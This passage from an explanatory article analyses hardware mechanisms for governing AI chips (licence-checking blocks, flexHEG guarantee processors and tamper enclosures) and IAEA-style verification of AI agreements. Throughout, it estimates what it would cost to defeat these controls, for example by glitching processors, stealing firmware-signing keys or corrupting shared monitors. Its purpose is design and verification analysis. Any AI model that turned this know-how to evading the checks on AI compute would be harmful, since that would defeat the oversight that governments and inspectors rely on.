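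The stronger argument for copies is that altering them one by one takes an attacker a long time. If 99.99% of alterations succeed, an attacker who abandons a chip after the first failure makes about 17,000 alterations for every chip unlocked. If each took only a minute, one machine would need 12 days per chip, and 100 machines would need more than three years for 10,000 chips, which is about as long as an AI accelerator stays in service. Petrie adds that the most advanced chips have features too small for the most common ion-beam tools to resolve, although a state may have better tools.

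### Three ways to build a different block

The main design relies on random numbers and public-key signatures. Petrie sketches three alternatives that do without one or both.

The design with no random-number generator makes each nonce from the block's identity number and a count of the licences it has used. It stores the count in antifuses, tiny connections that a circuit can close once and never reopen. Daily licences for five years need 1,825 antifuses, so Petrie allows 2,000, which leaves 175 for extra licences after restarts. Writing an antifuse takes a high voltage, and several blocks would probably share the circuit that supplies it. An attacker who cut that supply might stop the count and use an old licence again. A block could guard against this by checking that the count has gone up before it starts working.

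The design with no public-key cryptography uses AES, a cipher in which the authority and the block share a secret key. This protects against a quantum computer that could forge ordinary signatures, but it puts a secret on the chip that an attacker could extract. Petrie would give each block its own key, so that extracting one doesn't let the attacker license the other blocks. The authority would then have to store 10 billion keys for a million chips. They would fit on one disk, and a thief who copied it could license all of those blocks.

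The last design uses no cryptography. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits, and the authority keeps a copy. The block selects 50 positions at random, and a licence consists of the correct bit values at those positions. Each licence reveals up to 50 bits to the owner, so Petrie suggests monthly renewal and allows for 100 licences in five years. At worst, the owner would then know half the bits. Petrie calculates that the owner would still need about 2^25 guesses to fake a licence, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

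That figure is too high if the block chooses new positions after each wrong answer. The owner would know half of the requested bits and guess half of the others correctly, so each bit would have a three in four chance of being right. The chance of getting all 50 right would be 0.75^50, or one in 1.8 million, so a successful guess would take about three weeks on average. The owner could also guess at many blocks at the same time. Doubling both the stored bits and the bits per licence would fix this by reducing the chance to one in 3 trillion.

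The four designs have some parts in common:

| Design | Random numbers | Public-key signatures | Secret on the chip | Antifuses written during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No random-number generator | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No public-key cryptography | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No cryptography | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Three of the four designs need unpredictable nonces. An attacker who could make the random-number generators repeat their output could reuse old licences in all three. Defeating the fourth would then take only one more break, of either the signature method or the antifuse supply. If each break costs $20m, defeating all four designs costs $40m, rather than the $80m for four separate breaks. Petrie proposes that blocks mix several sources of randomness, which would strengthen the random-number generation that most of the designs rely on.

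### Why different algorithms matter

A block's signature method is fixed once the chip leaves the factory, but it can later become cheaper to break. In November 2026, for example, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working under human guidance, had found two ways to make 1024-bit RSA cheaper to attack. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), the company considers keys safe if they have 2,048 bits or more, as they do in almost all modern systems.

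Many signature standards add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it. Cryptographers knew that padding made forgery harder, but not how much it helped if an attacker could get data of their choice signed. DeepMind found that it stops helping once the attacker controls about half of the signed block. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two agents reproduced an earlier forgery in 391 core-years (years of work for one processor core) instead of 1,380. They used a simulated signing device, and most of the saving came from better code. Finding the private key would have taken at least 500,000 core-years.

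The forgery requires about 4 billion signatures from the device under attack. Most attackers could not collect that many, but a licensing authority signs numbers for chip owners as a service. An owner with 10,000 chips and 10,000 blocks on each would legitimately request 100 million signatures a day and reach 4 billion in 40 days. This attack would not work against the main block design, which uses a different signature method, or against any signer that hashes each request itself.

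The other finding, according to WATTBA, is that DeepMind's method would reduce the work of breaking each additional 1024-bit RSA key by a factor of about 30. *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) had already shown that attackers can share work between RSA keys of the same length. Antipov adds that the shared preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key, and that nobody has yet implemented the method. On those figures, breaking ten keys would take at most about a third more work than breaking one.

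Petrie suggests using different authorisation keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys limit the damage if someone steals one, but they may add little protection if someone finds a weakness in the algorithm, just as extra copies of a block don't protect against a flaw in its design.

Using different algorithms gives better protection, and Petrie wants several of them to resist quantum computers, but these newer methods have their own risks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for quantum-resistant signatures. Doubling HAWK's key size would remove many of its advantages. In December, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) described another AI discovery, a quantum attack on the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations,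 so it is not a practical threat. A panel of cryptographers nevertheless advised organisations to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. HAWK and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, so a chip that used only those two would not fully follow that advice.

Using different algorithms in different blocks guards against one of them being broken, as hybrid key exchange did for Chrome users when SIKE failed. An attacker who can forge licences for one algorithm still can't run the chip, provided that blocks using the other algorithm control logic the chip needs.

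### What the blocks still share

Blocks with different designs still come from the same chipmaker and factory, and need licences from the same authority. Petrie proposes countermeasures for each of these, and for the circuits that supply power:

| What the blocks share | How it could defeat many of them | Proposed countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Engineers could add a backdoor or leave a route through the chip that no block controls | Audit the final design and make sure several blocks control every route |
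| Factory | Insiders could alter the circuits during production | Take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips |
| Licence authority's keys | A thief could sign unlimited licences | Require several independent parties to sign, keep keys in secure hardware and use different keys for different batches |
| Power circuits | A glitch could reach many blocks, or a lost high-voltage supply could stop their licence counts | Randomise the timing of checks, add glitch detectors and include blocks that don't write antifuses |

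Sampling works best against a backdoor in a whole production run, because any chip in the sample would contain it. If the factory altered only one chip in 100, inspectors would have to take apart about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered chip. They would also have to recognise the change among billions of transistors, which is an unsolved research problem. Chips that hold secret keys need further protection, since someone in the factory could copy the keys without altering any circuits.

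The authority's keys are probably the most valuable target, because stealing them requires no work on the chips. Requiring several parties to sign makes theft harder only if they store their keys separately and no single administrator can access all of them. Losing the keys would be nearly as bad, since every chip that depended on them would eventually stop. Petrie therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

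Ansari criticises the design because its blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. An attacker who has a chip can start studying a block immediately. A security processor inside a sealed enclosure would be easier to protect physically, but all the security would then depend on that one processor. Ansari prefers the enclosed processor for international verification, and classes embedded off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

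The criticism is strongest for the effort of discovering an attack, since thousands of exposed copies give attackers plenty to study. It is weaker for the effort of unlocking each chip, because the attacker still has to deal with every essential block. A designer could also put the whole chip in an enclosure, which Petrie lists among the possible countermeasures. To alter the blocks, an attacker would then have to open every chip's enclosure without triggering it. A forged licence would still get through the enclosure, as Bond and Clayton's commands did on the IBM 4758.

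## The flexHEG design: a separate security processor inside a sealed enclosure

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts the security logic into one extra processor, the "guarantee processor", and seals it in an enclosure with the AI chip. Petrie helped to design flexHEG five months before he proposed almost the opposite, thousands of exposed security blocks. He and his colleagues want the guarantee processor to take the place of an inspector whom every state would trust. It sits between the chip and the outside world, checks what goes in and out, and signs statements about the chip's work without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules by stopping the chip.

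The idea came from David Dalrymple, who wrote the joint report with three others. He originally wanted a device with no software bugs that nobody could tamper with, so that it could enforce agreed rules without reporting to any authority. According to the joint report, this is out of reach for early versions, which may have to compromise on security and would probably need occasional physical inspections.

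An attacker may need to defeat only one of the design's two layers, the guarantee processor or the enclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in the processor's firmware can exploit it through the device's ordinary connections without opening the enclosure, as Bond and Clayton did with IBM's 4758. If an attacker can open the enclosure without setting off its defences, they may be able to disconnect the processor instead of attacking its firmware.

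### What the guarantee processor checks

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several places to put the processor. Building it into the AI chip would be most secure, because signals that never leave the chip are hard to alter. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development. A separate component could go into existing servers sooner, but it would be easier to detach from the chip it monitors. For outside developers, they find the network card most promising, which is the part that carries data between a server and the rest of the data centre.

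They call a component in this position an interlock. If all data has to pass through it, nobody needs to trust the inner workings of the AI chip. Interlocks could, for example, count the computation behind a large training run:

1. Each device restarts to clear its memory, then gives itself a new identity and a count of zero.
2. It counts the operations that its own chip performs.
3. When it sends data to another device, it attaches a list of every device that contributed and how many operations each performed.
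4. The receiving device adds any new entries to its own list. If a device is on both lists, it keeps the higher count.

The separate entries prevent double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and a second performs another 1,000 and sends the result back, the list adds up to 3,000, whereas a single running total would reach 5,000.

The guarantee processor can also recompute a random sample of the chip's results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to check the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If the processor rechecks one result in 192, a single falsified result will probably go undetected. The chance of falsifying 1,000 results undetected is (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%. These odds multiply because the owner can't tell which results the processor will check, but the checks offer no protection once an attacker controls the processor.

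An owner could also get around the count without breaking any protection, by training a model up to the permitted limit and then feeding it into a new run as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor should approve outside data, or that the chips should accept it only after a long delay. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, an owner would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

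One broken device could weaken others too. To save computation, each device would encrypt its messages to all recipients under the same key. An attacker who broke one recipient could therefore read or forge messages from every device that sent data to it, and might be able to falsify their counts. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key that recipients don't have.

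### Three kinds of enclosure

Besides tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures, Petrie and Aarne describe walls that supply a key, which disappears when someone damages them:

| Enclosure | What a break-in does | What the attacker has to add to the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Leaves marks for an inspector to find | A way to hide the damage on each device |
| Tamper-responsive | Triggers a circuit that wipes keys or disables the chip | A way in that triggers no sensor |
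| Walls that supply a key | Changes the walls, so the device can't recreate its key | A way to read the key without damaging the walls, or to run the chip without it |

A tamper-evident enclosure would be the quickest to develop. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing seals and cameras to AI chips within one to three years. But the enclosure only deters owners who want to hide what they are doing. A state that openly abandons an agreement doesn't care whether inspectors find signs of tampering, so the enclosure does almost nothing to hinder it.

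A tamper-responsive enclosure also works against attackers who don't hide their tampering. Several sensors could each trigger the response independently, and a battery would keep them running if someone unplugged the device. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper-response circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The separation should also stop an attacker who has taken over the processor from switching off the sensors.

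The tamper response has to be reliable, because the cost of physical attacks multiplies only if failed attempts ruin chips. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a conference talk abstract, describes trials of physical destruction in which some set-ups pulverised the chip and others left it intact.

The third kind of enclosure relies on a physically unclonable function, which turns tiny differences between manufactured objects into a secret number. The walls could contain a conductive mesh whose exact electrical properties differ between enclosures. The device measures the mesh and calculates a key from the result. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements and so destroys the key, even if the device has no power. But the calculation may take seconds, so a running device would need active sensors as well. An attacker might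 also read the key from the circuits that use it, unless reaching those circuits would damage the mesh.

Destroying the key disables the chip only if the chip needs something that the key unlocks. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the chip's firmware or calibration settings. But they warn that sophisticated attackers would "only need to acquire this firmware once" to unlock all their devices, and that a single rogue employee at the chipmaker could leak it. Secure boot might not help, because the leaked firmware would be genuine.

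A leak would replace a separate obstacle on every device with a single identification cost. If arranging the leak cost $5m, an attacker with 10,000 chips would pay $500 per chip, plus the cost of opening the enclosures, which would no longer require care. Antifuses throughout the AI chip would avoid this problem. If the sensors detected a break-in, a high voltage would close enough of these connections to ruin the circuits permanently, and no leaked file could repair them. But chipmakers would have to design the antifuses into the chip from the start.

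The attacker's cost per chip also depends on how many chips the enclosure holds. It could surround one chip or a whole rack, such as Nvidia's 72-chip NVL72. Suppose each attempt to open an enclosure costs $500,000 in specialist work, succeeds half the time and destroys everything inside if it fails. If chips cost $30,000 each and have individual enclosures, an attacker would pay about $1.06m on average for each chip unlocked. If the enclosure surrounds the rack, the average falls to about $74,000 per chip, because one success unlocks all 72.

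Large enclosures also make repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne cite a 16,000-chip Meta training run that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. At that rate, a 72-chip rack would have about one interruption a month. Any that required a repair inside the rack would give the owner a legitimate reason to open the enclosure. Spare chips inside it would reduce the number of repairs.

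Designers could put small enclosures around individual chips and a larger one around the group. The outer enclosure would make it harder for attackers to position tools against the inner ones. Petrie and Aarne still expect that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, and find it difficult to estimate how much it would cost them to defeat each additional device.

### Processors from three manufacturers

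Rival states would also worry that the maker of the guarantee processor had added a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting processors from several manufacturers in each device, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the outputs. Engineers use a similar method, called lock-step, to keep safety-critical systems working when one part fails.

What this gains depends on the rule for settling disagreements. In the table, an attacker has a 0.2 chance of breaking each processor, independently of the others:

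| Rule | Chance that the attacker can permit forbidden use | Chance that the attacker can block lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| One processor decides | 20% | 20% |
| Two of three decide | about 10% | about 10% |
| All three must agree before the chip runs | 0.8% | about 49% |

With two-of-three voting, an attacker must break two processors, whether to permit forbidden use or to block lawful use. If the three processors cost $20m, $30m and $40m to break, the attacker breaks the cheapest two for $50m. Strengthening the strongest processor therefore doesn't raise the attacker's cost. If all three must agree to permit a use, permitting forbidden use costs $90m, but blocking lawful use costs only $20m.

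Petrie and Aarne warn in a footnote that using several manufacturers may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip. A state would be unlikely to accept a device that let a rival's manufacturer switch off its data centres. Two-of-three voting stops a single processor from doing this, but a state that controls one of the manufacturers needs to break only one more processor to control the vote.

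The three processors would still run the same software. If that software wrongly classifies a forbidden computation as permitted, all three will give the same wrong answer. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of finding such a flaw. Under the rule that all three must agree, the chance of permitting forbidden use rises from 0.8% to almost 6%.

In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) argues that software without exploitable bugs is possible, citing a DARPA project that ran from 2013 to 2017. Such software would remove much of this common weakness. But a program can follow its specification and still enforce a badly written rule, and Petrie and Aarne list exploiting such rules as a separate kind of attack. Giving each processor different software would help with coding mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, but the processors might then disagree about lawful work.

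The processors also share their inputs and the circuit that compares their outputs. An attacker who feeds all of them the same false data, or takes control of that circuit, doesn't need to break any of them. Splitting a key among the three, so that the chip can run only if two of them contribute their parts, would avoid relying on a single comparison circuit.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the checks on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure may make them easier to inspect. Users can also arrange the same logic in many different ways, so a factory can't easily tell where to place a backdoor.

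### What current AI chips lack

A flexHEG device needs protections that AI chips don't yet have. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft, lists many of them. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to protect AI models from the most capable states. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1bn and expertise years ahead of published research.

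On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on an enclave in the server's main processor. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control both functions itself, so that it stays secure even if an attacker controls the server. The TEE.fail attack exploited this kind of dependence when it defeated Nvidia's attestation through Intel's enclave.

Chipmakers leave physical attacks out of scope, but SL5 would require tamper protection for the computing cores and memory as well as the root of trust, because the chip has to decrypt data to work on it. Nvidia's newer Rubin generation offers encryption across a whole rack, according to the trade site VentureBeat. That addresses another SL5 requirement, protecting data as it travels between chips, but it doesn't stop someone from tampering with a chip.

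Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to extract data, much as Bond and Clayton combined the 4758's commands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that firmware could allow only approved sequences of operations. They add that firmware implements the chip's other protections, so an attacker who can modify it can turn off memory isolation, attestation and encryption together. Because these three protections share this weakness, they are not independent layers.

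Thiergart and colleagues are cautious about using several suppliers. Their draft includes NIST guidance that diversity makes an attacker's work harder but also adds complexity that can lead to mistakes. They require different suppliers only for the devices that encrypt traffic between facilities. At least two of these devices must work in series, so an eavesdropper has to break them all. Elsewhere, they recommend different suppliers where feasible.

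SL5 relies partly on a company's guards and staff checks, which offer little protection against the chip's owner. A chip that met the SL5 requirements would be a good starting point for flexHEG, but it would still need rules that its owner could not change.

### Prototypes without a published attack test

Several groups are developing parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors an AI chip's power use from outside. A team listed on PL Network, a technology directory, says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at a security forum. According to a hiring post by jonathan h, TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, claims that its product prevents nanometre-scale changes to a chip.

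In November 2026, AMD introduced a product similar to one component flexHEG needs. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) describes programmable chips with a second piece of silicon bonded across the back. This layer contains sensors, and the chip won't start if someone tampers with or removes the layer. Such a chip could run the guarantee processor's checks, but the AI chip beside it would still need its own protection.

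As of December 2026, no team seems to have published a red-team test of a complete flexHEG device. In an essay for the think tank IFP, a flexHEG co-author proposes a three-year programme costing about $30m to reach a mature prototype. Petrie and Aarne estimate $10m to $100m for a version that works with leading AI chips. Any estimate of the cost of breaking all the layers is a guess until testers use such a device to measure what each layer costs to break and how much of that work carries over to the next.

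### What three breaks might cost

An invented example shows how wrong such a guess could be. Suppose an attacker has to open the enclosure without triggering its tamper response, glitch the guarantee processor's secure boot and disable the interlock. Three separate teams would need $22m, $20m and $18m to find these breaks, or $60m in total.

Each of those figures includes the same $15m laboratory, which an attacker needs to build only once. The rest of the work costs $7m, $5m and $3m, so the total is $30m. A fourth layer that would cost $20m to break on its own, but needs the same laboratory, would add only $5m.

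Now suppose that the attacker could steal the key that authorises firmware updates for $25m. The attacker could then sign an update that removes every rule, and the guarantee processor would install it with the enclosure still sealed. None of the three breaks would be necessary. Petrie and Aarne would make this harder by requiring several parties to approve each update. If the attacker had to steal three keys at $25m each, the thefts would cost $75m and the laboratory would again be cheaper:

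| Assumption | Cheapest way to discover or acquire an attack |
|---|---|
| Three breaks that share nothing | $60m |
| Three breaks that share a $15m laboratory | $30m |
| One stolen key replaces all three breaks | $25m |
| An update needs three keys, each costing $25m to steal | $30m |

Supporters of layering could object that layers also slow an attacker down, require rarer combinations of skills and increase the number of chips the attacker loses. The example leaves out time and lost chips, and includes skills only as far as money can buy them.

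Extra layers delay an attacker only slightly if separate teams can study them at the same time. Regular updates could limit how long a firmware flaw stays exploitable, and Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor should block the chip if its owner doesn't install them on schedule, for example every three months. This won't work against an owner who already controls the guarantee processor and can remove the block.

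The need for rare skills is a serious obstacle for a criminal group, which may not find people who can both open enclosures and glitch processors. It is less of an obstacle for a state. Petrie and Aarne consider a government that openly breaks a treaty and assigns thousands of technical experts to the attack. Three breaks that use the same laboratory may also require many of the same skills.

The loss of chips is the strongest part of the objection. In the earlier example, where every failed attempt destroyed a $30,000 chip and each step succeeded half the time, two layers cost the attacker $150,000 per unlocked chip. A third layer raises this to $310,000, or $3.1bn for 10,000 chips, about a hundred times the $30m spent on discovery. If practice raises the success rate to 90%, the cost for 10,000 chips falls to about $600m, still twenty times the cost of discovery.

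An attacker with stolen signing keys loses no chips and can send the same update to one device or 10,000. When the total cost includes attacking each chip, stealing the keys is the cheapest route, even if the attacker needs three. Requiring three keys therefore raises the cost of unlocking 10,000 chips from $25m to $75m, while adding a fourth physical layer instead would leave it at $25m.

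## Checks from outside the chip: nuclear seals and proposed AI verification

A stolen signing key could unlock every flexHEG device that accepts it, but it would not change the reading on a power meter outside the data centre or stop a technician who knew about the theft from reporting it. Outside checks like these make it more likely that somebody will find out if an owner breaks an agreement, but they don't prevent the owner from breaking it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has combined such checks for decades, and proposals for AI agreements often use it as a model.

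### Two devices on every route

IAEA inspectors measure a state's nuclear material and compare the results with its records. Between visits they rely on containment and surveillance. Containment means physical barriers, such as the walls of a store or the lid of a cask, which inspectors usually close with seals. Surveillance mostly means cameras. Anyone can cut a seal, but the next inspector should notice. The IAEA reports that its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, although Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, puts the number at over 17,000.

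The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) describes how to combine these devices in a dual system. Designers start from the plausible diversion paths, meaning the routes by which someone could remove material. Two devices must cover each path, so that no plausible path bypasses them, and they must be "functionally independent" and not "subject to a common tampering or failure mode". The IAEA's examples are two different types of seal, or seals plus surveillance. It treats a second device of the same type as a backup, which helps if one breaks down but not if someone has learned how to defeat that type.

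Suppose a cask of spent fuel has a seal on its lid and a camera pointing at it. To steal the fuel undetected, a thief has to open and reclose the seal without leaving marks and also keep the work out of the recording. Skill with seals is little help in falsifying video. But the same people install both devices and review their results.

Inspectors accept the result only if both devices worked properly, the data match the operator's declarations and there is no sign of tampering. A broken seal or a failure of the lights in front of the camera requires follow-up under the plan for that facility. Neither proves that anything is missing, since seals, for example, sometimes break by accident. Inspectors ultimately resolve the question by verifying the nuclear material itself. According to an early article in the IAEA Bulletin, this can be very expensive and slow, and a duplicate instrument may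 avoid the need for it.

The 2022 edition of the glossary still includes dual systems, which the IAEA describes as "normally applied if verification of nuclear material is difficult", but it no longer states the conditions about independence. A glossary explains terms and doesn't set inspection rules, so the omission is weak evidence that practice has changed. Independence has probably become more important, because much of the world's nuclear material now sits in thick-walled casks or shielded pipes, where inspectors can't easily measure it again, according to ESARDA (2021), a European association for safeguards research.

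### How quickly seals fail

Two devices protect a cask only if each is hard to defeat. Roger Johnston's team, at the US national laboratories Los Alamos and later Argonne, spent years testing whether seals are hard to defeat. To defeat a seal, an attacker must open it and reseal or replace it without anyone noticing. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that the team defeated all 79 designs it tried, using quick, low-tech methods. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia extended the work to 94 seals, including electronic ones, and defeated them all.

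By the time of Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, the total had reached 244, of which 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards. Their measurements separate the effort of discovering an attack from the effort of repeating it:

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
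| Time to carry out the attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |

The means are higher because a few seals were much harder to defeat than the rest. More expensive seals were only slightly stronger, with each extra dollar adding about a quarter of a second to the attack. These figures cover everything from simple mechanical seals to advanced electronic ones, so they may understate how hard it is to defeat the seals that nuclear inspectors rely on most.

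Johnston and Warner stress that defeating a seal mostly means fooling people. In 2006 they asked 71 tamper-detection experts to examine packages, some of which a college student had opened with low-tech methods. The experts did no better than chance.

Several weak seals can therefore create false confidence. If each seal took the median time to defeat, an attacker could get through five in less than four minutes, and would need to devise only one method if they were all of the same type. Yet a manager who sees five seals may feel safer and examine each less carefully, as Parks found with layered computer defences. Ansari similarly warns that AI hardware policies that ignore determined opponents may create a false sense of security and delay something better.

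An article in Disarmament Diplomacy criticises the IAEA's habit of adopting American domestic equipment, including two of its seals, with only minor changes. A domestic seal helps a government catch thieves, but an international inspector has to consider that the government itself may be the thief, and designers of governed AI chips face the same problem.

Johnston and Warner say most of their attacks have cheap countermeasures, provided that inspectors know what to look for and have practised. They also built more than 20 "anti-evidence" seals. An ordinary seal stores signs of tampering, which an attacker can hide or repair. An anti-evidence seal holds a secret from the start and erases it when someone opens the container, so the attacker would have to recreate something they never knew. The tamper-responsive enclosures proposed for AI chips use the same principle. Both need long-lasting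 batteries and sensors that an attacker can't bypass.

### What independent checks gain

Suppose an agreement has three checks and each misses a violation half the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight, so the chance of detection rises from 50% with one check to 87.5% with three.

Now suppose each check misses half the time because an accomplice of the violator disables it. If one person looks after all three checks, the checks will tend to fail together, and the chance of missing the violation stays at one in two. If the host state can reliably defeat all three, they will never detect the violation.

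Intermediate cases are more likely. Let q be the chance that the violator has an insider who can defeat every check. Otherwise, the three checks work independently. The chance of missing a violation is then:

q + (1 − q)/8

With q = 0.1, this is about 21%, compared with 12.5% without such an insider. A fourth check cuts it to about 16%, but adding more checks can't bring it below 10% if the same insider can defeat them all. At some point it is better to spend money on keeping the checks under separate control.

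Outside checks have an advantage over layers on a chip because the violator usually gets only one chance. An owner who fails to break a chip in a private laboratory can try again on another, but tampering found at an inspection may expose the entire violation. The chances of evading each independent check therefore multiply, while the effort of preparing only adds, because the violator has to learn to defeat both the seal and the camera.

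Practice reduces this advantage. Anyone can buy a commercial seal and work on it at home until the method is reliable, much as Johnston's team did, but it is much harder to test in advance whether a colleague will talk.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three checks wrongly signals a violation in 5% of years, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given year is about 14%. With six checks, it is about 26%. For nuclear material, inspectors can find out whether an alarm is real by measuring again. An AI agreement would need a similar way to resolve alarms, or governments might learn to ignore them.

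### Six ways to verify an AI agreement

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They consider agreements about large-scale AI work, which they define as work using thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state has described its declared work truthfully and that it isn't doing other work in secret, either on known chips or in a hidden data centre.

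| Layer | What it would check | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Records that chips keep of their own work | Honest suppliers, and chips that their owners can't alter |
| Network taps | Data travelling between chips | Tapping devices that both sides have examined, and secure computers to analyse the data |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs, compared with the declared work | Accurate estimates of how much power the work needs, and secure computers to repeat some of it |
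| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | At least one person who knows about the violation and is willing to report it |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Staff who can't all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Access to the other state's secrets |

They count flexHEG devices as a form of network tap, so all the protections inside one device make up only one of the six layers.

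Repeating part of the declared work is the closest equivalent to remeasuring nuclear material. A state might declare that it spent a month training a model and hand over copies saved at different stages. Inspectors could rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. They would use power readings to estimate whether the chips had time for anything else.

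Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, emphasise that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, a chip could prove its location by responding quickly to messages from nearby servers, but an owner who extracted its private key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Inspectors could instead count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Using both methods would give much of the independence that the IAEA wanted in 2001, because a stolen key wouldn't hide a missing chip from inspectors.

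### What the six layers share

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent" and argue that each could verify compliance alone if states developed it fully. If the layers were completely independent and each missed a violation half the time, all six would miss it one time in 64.

The proposal's list of requirements suggests that some layers overlap. Network taps and analog sensors both need secure computers for analysis, so a state that corrupted those computers could defeat both layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on the same staff being willing to talk. A state might defeat both by using a small, committed team or by threatening employees' families.

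Suppose the three technical layers always fail together, and whistleblowers and interviews always fail as a pair. Counting intelligence, that leaves three independent checks, and the chance of missing a violation rises from one in 64 to one in eight. This is pessimistic, since a power meter and a chip's own records have little in common unless someone corrupts the analysis. But a host state controls the building, the electricity supply and the police, so it has more ways to interfere with several layers at once than any private owner.

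Factories are another possible shared weakness. Network taps and sensors also contain chips, so their makers would need to be independent of whoever makes the AI chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects chip production well enough. It recommends several layers there too, with the strongest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most harm.

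Intelligence depends least on the host's cooperation, because a rival can gather it without permission. But other countries may find it hard to tell whether the rival's evidence is genuine. Intelligence also matters most for hidden data centres, where inspectors have no taps or sensors. The IAEA's rule about covering every path is useful here, because a state that could secretly move its chips would avoid all the devices attached to its declared ones. Baker and colleagues therefore give each layer its own way of looking for undeclared work.

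Nobody knows how often each layer would miss a violation. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy when the operator isn't trying to hide the training, but researchers haven't systematically tested the software against operators who are. No published study measures how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes considerable progress. The layers based on people could start sooner, although their effectiveness is unclear.

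### Evidence instead of perfect resistance

Ansari argues that AI hardware should aim for tamper-evident assurance, as the IAEA does, rather than casings that nobody can defeat. A protection used against companies and well-funded private groups only has to make cheating more expensive than complying, but one used against a state has to leave evidence. Inspectors might find that evidence on the casing, in a cross-section of the chip or in a register that doesn't match the chips they count.

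The number of chips in a large AI project makes this standard easier to meet. The IAEA estimates how many items inspectors must sample with the formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number that someone has tampered with and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 sealed chips and its owner has opened 1,000. Inspectors need to examine only 23 chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one that was opened. If the owner has opened 100, they need to examine 228, but the owner gains far less from opening 100 chips than from opening 1,000.

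The formula holds only if inspectors always recognise tampering. If they recognise it only half the time, they need to examine about 45 chips instead of 23. Checking more chips can therefore make up for mediocre inspection if the inspectors' mistakes are independent, but not if the owner has found a way to tamper that leaves no recognisable marks. Johnston's test with 71 experts suggests that such tampering is a serious risk for casings that rely on visual inspection. Chip casings would need electronic or anti-evidence seals, and testers would have to attack them before anyone relied on them.

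Ansari's argument works well for physical attacks, because each altered chip is another chance to discover the tampering. Detecting attacks that leave the casing untouched would require other evidence, such as a power reading that doesn't match the declared work.

Ansari acknowledges that the nuclear comparison has limits. Nuclear material is radioactive, so it is easier to detect at a border than a box of chips. The IAEA took decades to develop its system and works only with the consent of the states it inspects.

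### Finding out in time

Detection is of little use if it comes too late for anyone to respond. The IAEA therefore estimates how quickly a state could turn each kind of nuclear material into parts for a bomb, and it more frequently inspects the materials that could be converted sooner. Its estimates range from about a week for plutonium metal to about a year for low-enriched uranium.

An AI agreement would need a similar calculation. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 90 days and begins just after an inspection. Inspectors return every 30 days and need 14 days to confirm tampering, and governments take another 30 days to agree on a response. The response comes on day 74, 16 days before the run ends. If inspectors return only every 90 days, it comes on day 134, about six weeks after the run ends. A state that used twice as many chips might finish in 45 days, before the response even with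 monthly inspections.

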